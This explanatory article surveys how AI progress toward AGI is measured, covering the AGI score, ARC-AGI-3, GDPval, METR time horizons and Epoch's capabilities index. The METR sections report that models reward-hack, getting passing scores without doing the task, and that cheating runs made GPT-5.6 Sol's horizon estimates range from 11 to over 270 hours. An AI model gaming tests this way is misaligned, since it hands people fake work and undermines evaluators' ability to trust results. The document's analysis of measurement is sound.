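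If the total score keeps rising as fast as it did between GPT-4 and GPT-5, by 30 points in 29 months, it will reach 95% in about September 2028. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) uses a different method and reaches a similar date. Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, estimates a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

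The forecast is based on a review of the abilities where GPT-5 lost points. Some of the weaknesses seem to come from poor visual perception. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual IQ test, the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the puzzles as text. On part of a spatial reasoning test, GPT-4o scored 43.8%, GPT-5 scored 70.8%, and people average 88.9%. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps. The exception is long-term memory storage, which they think needs a breakthrough comparable to the first reasoning models.

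### Objections to the score

Equal weighting is the most obvious weakness of the AGI score. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a 90% result on speed would add nine points to the total of a system that retains nothing between sessions. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth and accept that other weights could be reasonable.

Changing the weights would not fully answer the objection, because any weighted sum lets strengths make up for a missing ability. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that the score is an arithmetic mean and proposes a measure based on coherence instead. The rule for combining abilities can matter more than the test results. For example, a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten ability scores and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 zero because its memory score is zero. The profile in the table is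 more informative than either zero or 57%, since neither number describes GPT-5 well.

What counts as having an ability is also debatable. Models lack long-term memory, so users often put everything a model needs into one very long input. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create an illusion of generality, since they are expensive and fail on work that needs weeks of accumulated context. But where a workaround succeeds, a score that ignores it understates what the system can do.

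A deeper objection is that Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory describes human minds. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so a short set of tests is good evidence of abilities it doesn't cover. That inference is much less reliable for GPT-5, which scored full marks in mathematics and zero in memory storage. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which also starts from human psychology, concedes that parts of human cognition may be irrelevant to AI and that AI systems probably have cognitive processes that people lack.

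The DeepMind framework deals with some of the other problems. It proposes giving the same private tasks, under the same conditions, to AI systems and a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Each system would then get a percentile for each of ten faculties, with no overall score. Scoring above the median on all ten is a clearer standard than matching a "well-educated adult", because 100% on the AGI score means mastery of every tested area, which many graduates would presumably not reach. But the framework has only been applied to hypothetical systems so far, and good tests of attention, metacognition, learning and social cognition are still lacking.

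### ARC-AGI and the efficiency of learning

A system can be good at a task because it learns quickly or because its training data covered the task thoroughly. The ARC-AGI tests try to measure only the first. François Chollet, who created them, proposed in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded and which runs the tests, defines AGI as a system that can learn everything people can, as efficiently as they do.

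Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. People need about 30 seconds per puzzle, and about 300 seconds for the harder puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that language models did poorly on ARC-AGI-1, even as they grew larger, until OpenAI released o1 and o3, which reason before answering.

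The foundation now thinks scores on both versions overstate how well models learn. It kept the test puzzles private, but a company can generate millions of similar ones and train on them. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched ARC's number codes to colours, such as 3 to green, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours.

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a handful of controls, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal, so it can learn only by acting and watching what happens. The test therefore measures efficiency by the number of actions a player needs on first meeting a game, not by thinking time or computing power. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates this action efficiency with learning efficiency.

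To score a completed level, the test divides the number of actions a person needed by the number the model needed and squares the result. If the person needed 10 actions and the model 20, the model scores 25%. If the model needed 50, it scores 4%, and official tests stop at that point to save money. Later levels count for more than earlier ones, and the score for very efficient play is capped. The human figure comes from a player near the middle of those who finished the level. The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, but a game qualified if as few as two of its ten testers completed it.

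ARC Prize (2026) reported that frontier AI scored 0.26% on ARC-AGI-3 when the test launched. The paper's April revision gives 0.50% for the best model, Claude Opus 4.6. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports later scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under ARC Prize's standard conditions and 99.9% under others.

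The two Astra scores come from different harnesses, the software that shows a model each screen and passes on its moves. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) had already argued that these features made a large difference for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

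Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter at the lowest reasoning setting, compared with 62.7% on the Standard harness at the maximum setting, so retaining context mattered more than extra reasoning. The widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% is misleading because only Sol's score came from the Standard harness, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. Only the Standard scores should be used to measure progress between models.

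The adapter result is still meaningful because OpenAI's features are general, and human players also remember what they were thinking a turn earlier. The foundation had warned against harnesses written specially for its games, one of which raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels, although the foundation had expected AI to keep needing more exploration than people even after it could solve the games.

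Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested at Astra's launch that people might look back on the model as the arrival of AGI. ARC Prize called the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but did not call Astra AGI. It had said from the start that a top score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules, predictable responses and definite goals, and the real world often has none of these. ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers any skill a human can acquire, and 55 semi-private games test only a small sample of those skills.

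### Tests built from paid work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, which ARC-AGI-3 does not test. OpenAI has a benchmark for such work, GDPval, but reported no GDPval result for Astra, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) draws tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Other experts from the same occupation compare a model's finished document, spreadsheet or design with a professional's, without knowing which is which. OpenAI has released 220 of the tasks with an automated grader. In 2025 the best models were approaching the quality of the professionals' work, and scores were rising roughly in a straight line.

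*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on whole projects that freelancers had completed for paying clients, in fields such as architecture, animation and game development. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. That figure shows how far apart results on the two tests were at the time, but it predates all the models of 2026 and is no guide to what AI can do now.

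The two results are compatible because the percentages mean different things. On GDPval, 50% means that experts prefer the model's work as often as the professional's. On the Remote Labor Index, 50% would mean that half of all projects were good enough to hand over. A whole project also has more places where a mistake can ruin the result. Suppose a project has ten parts and the client rejects it if any part is wrong. A model that gets each part right 70% of the time delivers an acceptable project only 2.8% of the time. At 90% per part, it succeeds 35% of the time. Modest gains on short tasks could therefore produce a sudden jump in success on long ones.

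The tests also differ in the work they cover. GDPval covers mostly office documents, which suit language models, while many of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index need video, audio or 3D models. Neither test covers everything an employer would need AI to do before replacing a worker with it, such as dealing with a client who changes the brief. GDPval is better for tracking how well AI does well-specified tasks, and the Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring whether AI can take over a job from start to finish.

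### Why percentages cannot settle the shape of growth

All these tests report scores as percentages, so no score can exceed 100. Suppose a model's ability rises by one unit a year, and its chance of solving a typical problem follows the logistic curve, a standard S-shaped formula in test theory. If the curve is centred on an ability of 4 and has a steepness of 1.5, the scores are as follows.

| Ability | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
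|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1.1% | 4.7% | 18.2% | 50.0% | 81.8% | 95.3% | 98.9% |
| Points gained in the year | – | 3.6 | 13.5 | 31.8 | 31.8 | 13.5 | 3.6 |

The first four scores alone look like acceleration and the last four look like a slowdown, even though ability rose steadily throughout. The middle of the curve is nearly straight, so the roughly linear rise on GDPval doesn't show that the underlying ability grew linearly. Plotting the scores on a logarithmic axis doesn't solve the problem, because the score grows by a smaller factor each year, so steady progress would look like a slowdown from the start.

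The curve is steepest when the problems are about equally hard, because a small improvement can then take a model from failing nearly all of them to solving nearly all. Something similar may have happened on ARC-AGI-3, where the foundation found that frontier models play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game. The scoring rule also squares efficiency, which steepens the rise further and makes even steady gains look like acceleration. The climb from 0.50% to 62.7% in about half a year is strong evidence of a large improvement, but it doesn't show that improvement sped up.

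The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025 with 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on a corrected set of 43. The scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI had found errors in 42% of the problems across all of FrontierMath. Errors can lower the highest possible score on a test. If seven of 50 answers in the key were wrong, a mathematician who solved every problem correctly would score 86%.

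Researchers can partly undo the S-curve by using odds, the ratio of problems solved to problems missed. Under the logistic curve, steady progress multiplies the odds by the same factor every year. But odds are unreliable near a perfect score, where a researcher would want to know whether progress was still speeding up. Astra missed one of 43 problems, so its odds were 42 to 1. One more mistake would have made them 20.5 to 1, and a perfect score would have made them infinite. Astra later solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

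Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that AI progress is outpacing the evaluations meant to measure it. A harder test gives scores room to rise again, but it starts a new S-curve with its own distribution of difficulty. Measuring progress over several years requires a scale that outlasts individual tests, such as the length of the tasks AI can complete or an index that combines many benchmarks.

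## Task time horizons: how long a task AI can complete

METR measured a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. This measure has no maximum, so one scale can cover both GPT-2, which managed tasks of about two seconds, and models that manage a full day's work.

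AI agents are models that use tools to carry out a job over many steps. According to METR's post introducing the method (2025), they often had the skills for each step but struggled to string many steps together. This makes a task's length a plausible stand-in for its difficulty. The time human experts needed for a task strongly predicted whether a model would succeed.

A two-hour horizon means that a model has an even chance of completing tasks that take a person two hours. A model that succeeds is usually several times faster than the person, so the horizon is not how long the model works alone. METR compares its two-hour tasks with what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the project would often need less time.

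### How METR calculates a horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Time Horizon 1.1, the version it introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks. The journalist Timothy B. Lee describes some of them in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The easiest, such as answering a question about a programming language's syntax, take a programmer a few seconds. Writing custom code for graphics chips to speed up a program that tests trading strategies takes about eight hours. The hardest tasks take about 30 hours. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.

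METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. A typical task gets about four attempts, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

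Testing a model takes at least a week or two. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it publishes the results, explains the procedure. Staff connect the model to a scaffold, which gives it tools and manages its steps, and adjust the scaffold on a small separate set of tasks. The model then attempts each task in the main set six times. Automatic searches and human reviewers look for reward hacks, in which a model gets a passing score without properly doing the task.

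The last step is to fit a logistic curve to the model's results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, and every doubling of t lowers it by β. When p is 50%, the odds are 1 to 1 and their logarithm is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). METR gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, so that no family dominates the result. To estimate the uncertainty, it repeats the calculation on many random samples of its data.

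### The 50% and 80% horizons

METR also reports the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. On the original suite, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The 50% horizon is 10.7 times as long, so a task must be halved in length 3.4 times to raise the chance of success from 50% to 80%. This raises the odds of success from even to 4 to 1, so each halving multiplies them by about 1.5, which corresponds to a β of 0.41.

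These two points determine the whole curve.

| Human time for the task | 5 min | 27 min | 1 h | 2 h | 4 h 49 min | 8 h | 16 h | 30 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.5 | 91% | 80% | 71% | 63% | 50% | 43% | 33% | 26% |

The curve of success rate against task length is shallow. If a model's chance of failing were the same for each minute of human work in a task, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, or 93 minutes for Opus 4.5. The actual figure is much shorter, which suggests that tasks of the same length differ widely in difficulty for AI. METR's results for GPT-5 support this. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50% horizon of around two hours therefore mostly reflected which tasks it could do, and only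 partly how consistent it was.

The 80% horizon is less informative than it looks. GPT-5 scored 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80% on the original suite, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was more than twice as long, but its 80% horizon was only two minutes longer. That small gain doesn't necessarily mean reliability had stalled. Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main developers, warns in a January 2026 note for METR that the two horizons are not independent estimates. Both come from the same two-parameter curve, which can't fit long and short tasks separately. When a model starts to solve long tasks that it used to fail, the curve flattens, and the 80% horizon can fall even if the model does just as well as before on short tasks.

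### Results from GPT-3.5 to Claude Mythos Preview

The table gives METR's estimates for some of the leading models, with 95% intervals for two of them.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Released 2022 | About 30 seconds | Original suite |
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | About 4 minutes | Suite 1.1 |
| o1 | Released December 2024 | About 40 minutes | Suite 1.1 |
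| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | About 3 hours | Suite 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Released November 2025 | 4 h 49 min (1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min) | Original suite |
| GPT-5.2 | Released December 2025 | About 6 hours | Suite 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours (5 to 66 hours) | Suite 1.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Added to METR's chart May 2026 | At least 16 hours | Suite 1.1 |

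The horizon grew at least 240-fold between GPT-4 and Mythos Preview, so a factor-of-two error in either figure would still leave a very large increase. Comparisons between neighbouring models are much less reliable. The intervals for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 mostly overlap, although Kwa points out that errors in comparing two models are somewhat smaller than the separate intervals suggest, because the models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. He still sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

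Changes to the method have moved the figures by similar amounts. Suite 1.1 added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, according to *METR Time Horizons*. In METR's January 2026 announcement of the suite, GPT-5's horizon was 3 hours 34 minutes, 56% longer than on the original suite. Opus 4.5's horizon rose by only 11%. METR did not test GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, so the long-run series combines results from two suites. The long-run trend was the same as before.

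In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in regularisation, a technique that keeps fitted curves from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones, according to METR's note on modelling assumptions (2026). This is probably why Joel Becker of METR put Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours in an interview with Lee, while Lee's article gives 12 hours.

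### Where the suite runs out

To estimate a model's time horizon well, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. By early 2026 it was running out of tasks that the best models would fail, and its February 2026 progress report described even the expanded suite as nearly saturated. The benchmark has no maximum score for models to approach. Saturation instead makes the estimates less precise, because METR can't tell from the suite how long a task would have to be for the model to fail it. When METR added Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

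A single task can then change the estimate a lot, as an invented example shows. Suppose a suite has four tasks of about 20 hours and a model solves two of them. Its odds of success at that length are 1 to 1, so its 50% horizon is 20 hours. If it solves a third task, the odds become 3 to 1. On a curve as shallow as that of Opus 4.5, the horizon then doubles 2.7 times, to about 130 hours. In practice, results on shorter tasks would limit the jump, but it would still be large. Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

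Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers could leave their jobs for that long.

Cheating by models caused even more uncertainty than the shortage of tasks. In June 2026 METR published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of about 11 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted runs in which the model had cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust. The highest is about 25 times the lowest, a larger gap than the one between the time horizons of GPT-5 and Opus 4.6.

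None of the simple rules for counting runs in which a model cheats is satisfactory. If METR counts them as failures, it may understate the ability of a model that could have done the task honestly but found a shortcut. If it counts them as successes, it credits the model with work it never did. Excluding them also distorts the result if models cheat mostly on tasks they would otherwise fail, because the remaining runs are then easier than the suite as a whole. For many practical purposes, the lowest figure, which counts cheating as failure, is the most relevant, because an employer who receives a fake solution has to find the deception and then do the job again.

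### Whether equal steps on the scale are equal gains

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in October 2026 by comparing four statistical models, using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models.

| Statistical model | How difficulty depends on human time | Tasks that take people equally long |
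|---|---|---|
| METR's original | Straight line in log time, with a separate slope for each AI | Equally hard |
| Baseline | Straight line in log time, with one slope for all AIs | Equally hard |
| Model 1 | Smooth rising curve with the same shape for all AIs | Equally hard |
| Model 2 | Smooth rising curve with the same shape for all AIs | Differ in difficulty, with related tasks more alike |

Model 2 comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. It assigns each AI an ability and each task a difficulty, then estimates how difficulty depends on human time. It also accounts for the tendency of repeated runs of the same AI on the same task to end the same way. If the runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs would be all successes or all failures, but the actual share was 83%. Six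 runs of one task therefore give much less information than one run of each of six different tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian then checked how well each statistical model predicted results that weren't used to fit it. They divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted the models to four groups and predicted the fifth, repeating this for each group. The baseline beat METR's original formula on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy, and Models 1 and 2 both beat the baseline on all 12. For most individual AIs the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence for the new models comes from all 26 AIs together.

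The largest improvement was for AIs of the GPT-4 era, with horizons of two to 15 minutes. For an AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take two. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Some of the new estimates for these AIs fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest AIs, the new and old curves nearly coincide, so the stretch where difficulty hardly rises does not undermine the recent figures.

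The study also supports METR on several points. Across the whole suite, the time a task takes humans is a good predictor of how hard it is for AI, and outside the flat stretch the relationship is close to the straight line that METR assumed. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They also plotted Model 2's ability scores without converting them into minutes, and once rescaled to fit METR's chart as closely as possible, the scores were almost identical to METR's series (R² = 0.996). METR's chart may therefore be a better measure of growth in ability than of growth in task length.

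The straight-line relationship between difficulty and human time may not continue past 30 hours, where the present tasks end. If tasks of 50 and 500 hours were about equally hard for AI, horizons would rise sharply with little gain in ability. If difficulty instead rose more steeply past 30 hours, horizons would seem to stall while AI kept improving. Nguyen and Fithian recommend plotting difficulty against human time whenever METR adds longer tasks, because a check that assumes a straight line would miss either change.

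They assumed that METR's tasks represent real work and that its figures for how long those tasks take humans are sound. The writer Nathan Witkin disputes both assumptions in *Against the METR graph*.

### Unrealistic tasks and a small group of engineers

Witkin's criticism of the tasks draws on METR's own description of them. A program has to be able to score each result, which leaves little room for open-ended work or judgement. The tasks don't involve other agents, a single mistake rarely ruins the attempt, and nothing changes unless the AI changes it. Kwa and colleagues turned such differences from real work into 16 "messiness" factors and scored every task of a minute or longer on them. No model completed more than 30% of the messier half, which Witkin thinks should have been the headline result.

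METR concedes most of this. It says on its web page that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower in a later study when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Kwa also expects some overestimation to be hard to avoid, because companies train models on automatically scored tasks, and a fair test would have to be more realistic than those. But the 30% figure comes from models from early 2025 or before and concerns how much AI could do at the time. It doesn't show that AI was improving more slowly on messy work.

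Models may also have memorised leaked answers. About a third of the tasks in HCAST, which supplied 97 of the original suite's 170 tasks, have public solutions. Witkin could identify 35 of the 46 HCAST task families that METR used. Eleven of these had public solutions, and in another ten the tasks themselves were public. Memorised answers would inflate some results more than others. Newer models may have memorised more of them, which could exaggerate the growth of time horizons as well as their level. METR's limitations note doesn't answer this concern.

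Witkin's most serious criticism is about the people whose completion times define the scale. For HCAST, METR recruited 140 engineers, mostly through its staff's professional networks. The original study used 286 successful attempts on 97 tasks, or about three per task, and Witkin considers a group this small and non-random useless for generalising about software engineers. METR also paid the engineers $50 to $100 an hour, so they earned more if they worked slowly.

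The bonuses partly offset that incentive. An engineer who completed a task received half their hourly rate for the average time everyone had spent on it, and the fastest engineer also received their full rate for that time. If the average was four hours, an engineer paid $100 an hour could earn $200 for success and another $400 for being fastest, compared with $100 for taking an extra hour. The bonuses therefore gave a strong incentive to work quickly only to engineers who hoped to be fastest.

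Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than their rate of growth. If every time is 50% too long, every horizon is 50% too long, but the growth rate doesn't change. Kwa adds that the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, so even errors that increase with length would have little effect on the rate. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blog post whose code was mostly written by AI, and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two engineers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and taking failed human attempts into account would raise them by 28–47%.

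Errors that affect only the longest tasks would be more damaging. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Kwa's, has pointed out that most of those tasks have no timed human attempts. If the estimated times for them are too high or too low, METR could misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025. Better engineers may also have done the harder tasks, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler could not test. If so, the recorded times for hard tasks are shorter than an average engineer would need, and METR is understating the growth of horizons.

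Witkin is therefore right that the scale doesn't represent software engineers in general. A horizon measured at five hours could easily have been three or ten with different people and conventions. But the criticism does much less to weaken the finding that horizons have grown several hundredfold, because no plausible error in timing people is that large.

### Whether half the time is enough

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responds to the alarm over the Mythos Preview result by arguing that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that reliability has always been generative AI's main weakness. He also rejects the idea that Mythos Preview "broke" METR's chart, since the same tasks leave plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95% success.

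Whether a 50% success rate is useful depends on how easily someone can check the work. Suppose a task takes a person five hours, an AI completes it half the time, and the person redoes it whenever the AI fails. If checking takes half an hour, the person spends three hours on average (half an hour checking plus half of five hours) and saves 40% of the time. If checking takes three hours, the average is 5.5 hours, which is longer than doing the task without the AI. Where an undetected error would be a disaster, even a 95% success rate may not be enough.

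Kwa agrees with Marcus on this. He writes that some tasks are only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more, and that a 50% horizon of a given length does not mean people can hand over all shorter tasks to AI. He also denies that doubling the horizon doubles the amount of automation. An AI that needs help half as often will probably have more complicated failures, which take longer to fix.

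METR defends the 50% mark on practical grounds. It says the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, and it expects the same at higher success rates. The similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve. Measuring a 99% horizon directly would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, by Kwa's estimate, and the share of faulty tasks would have to be well under 1%. If 2% were impossible to solve, no model could reach 99%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero. The curve for Opus 4.5 in the table above would put its 99% horizon at about seven seconds, but the data can't support extending the curve that far.

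Marcus is right that nobody knows how long a task current AI can do with near-perfect reliability, but only partly right about the room for improvement. The curve crosses 80% among shorter tasks, of which METR has many more. But its slope depends on results for long tasks, so the scarcity of long tasks affects the 80% horizon too.

He also attributes much of the recent progress to tools such as code interpreters rather than to the models themselves. METR tests models together with their scaffolds, so its figures include both kinds of improvement. The distinction hardly matters to someone deciding whether to use an AI agent, but it matters for a forecast if improvements from tools run out sooner than improvements in the models.

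### Other kinds of work

All of these figures describe software and closely related work. In other fields, METR found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons. Kwa reports that horizons in mathematics are close to those in software, while horizons for using a computer through its screen are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive images poorly. He estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

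In some fields, a time horizon may not be meaningful because how long a task takes people doesn't predict whether AI can do it. If an AI fails short tasks as often as long ones, there is no clear task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. Kwa cites SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, on which OpenAI found no relation between a job's price and a model's chance of success. Price should roughly reflect the hours an engineer needs, and Kwa doesn't know why the relation is missing. Nguyen and Fithian mention similar results for video understanding and for a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

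Horizons of months or years are also hard to interpret, because METR's tasks are self-contained and people rarely spend months on a job without consulting anyone. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or to do the whole project without any. Kwa sees no right answer as to which, because the present tasks involve no such exchanges. The forecaster Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons are already much shorter on real work than on METR's tasks, citing records from inside OpenAI and Google.

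METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), addressed some of these objections but warned that measurement is becoming more difficult. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models were weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding.

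In one of the new tests, models designed evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning, the training method behind much of the progress in coding and mathematics, works best when a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply to choices such as which research direction to pursue, where success is hard to define or takes a long time to confirm. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long questioned forecasts of rapid AI progress, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

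## Combined indices of many benchmarks

Measuring a time horizon requires creating new tasks and timing people on them. Reusing benchmark scores that companies and researchers already publish is much cheaper, but each benchmark distinguishes models only within a limited range of ability. Easy benchmarks saturate, and on a hard one such as FrontierMath, two early models may both score zero even though one is far better. Mixing easy and hard questions doesn't fully solve the problem. *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that spreading a fixed number of questions over many levels of difficulty leaves few at each level, which makes the results noisy.

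The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, now combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which had funding and two co-authors from Google DeepMind, describes the method. The calculation doesn't use release dates or computing power, so it doesn't assume that AI improves steadily.

### From test scores to one number

The index rests on a formula for the score a model should get on a benchmark:

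score = σ(α·(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope is steep when the questions are about equally hard. In item response theory, researchers apply the same formula to single exam questions, but Ho and colleagues apply it to a benchmark's average score because results for individual questions are often unavailable.

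In the invented example below, models X and Y took both an easy test and a hard one. An older model, W, took only the easy test, and a newer one, Z, took only the hard test.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 27% | Not taken | −1 |
| X | 50% | 18% | 0 |
| Y | 88% | 38% | 2 |
| Z | Not taken | 73% | 5 |

Let the easy test have a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The logarithm of a model's odds of success equals α·(C − D), so on the easy test it equals the model's capability: −1 for W, 0 for X and 2 for Y. On the hard test, the log odds are −1.5 for X and −0.5 for Y. Y is two units more capable than X and its log odds are 1 higher, so the hard test has a slope of 0.5. Y would need one more unit of capability to reach even odds, so the hard test's difficulty is 3. Z's log odds on the hard test are 1, which at a slope of 0.5 puts its capability two units above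 the difficulty, at 5. W and Z are therefore six units apart, although they have no test in common.

Real scores never fit the formula exactly, so Ho and colleagues chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that gave the smallest total squared error across 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models do little to connect one benchmark with another.

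The connections are weaker when a model's score on either test is close to 0 or 100%. For instance, Epoch AI lists five models with scores on both GSM8K (school-level word problems) and the OTIS Mock AIME (a practice exam for a mathematics competition). All five scored at least 82% on GSM8K and at most 7% on the OTIS Mock AIME, so most of the connection between the two has to come from benchmarks of intermediate difficulty.

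### How Epoch AI fixes the scale

Researchers have to choose the scale's zero point and unit, as they did for Celsius and Fahrenheit, because the benchmark scores don't determine them. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes no predicted score, because the formula uses only the difference between them. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving all the slopes also leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. For the published index, Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one unit on Ho and colleagues' scale equals about 24 points on the index. Epoch AI's rough plan, described in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, was to keep those two values as new benchmarks were added.

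An error in one of these reference points distorts the whole scale. The writer Benjamin Todd says in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic made such an error in the AECI, its own version of the index, when it assigned 130 to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the original June version. Epoch AI rates the October version at 134.3. If GPT-5 stayed at 150, the mistake would stretch the gap between the two models from 15.7 points to 20 and exaggerate every difference on the scale by 27%.

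The table gives the ECI of some of the models that set a record on release. The values come from one edition of Epoch AI's data, except the last, for GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch AI published in September 2026.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
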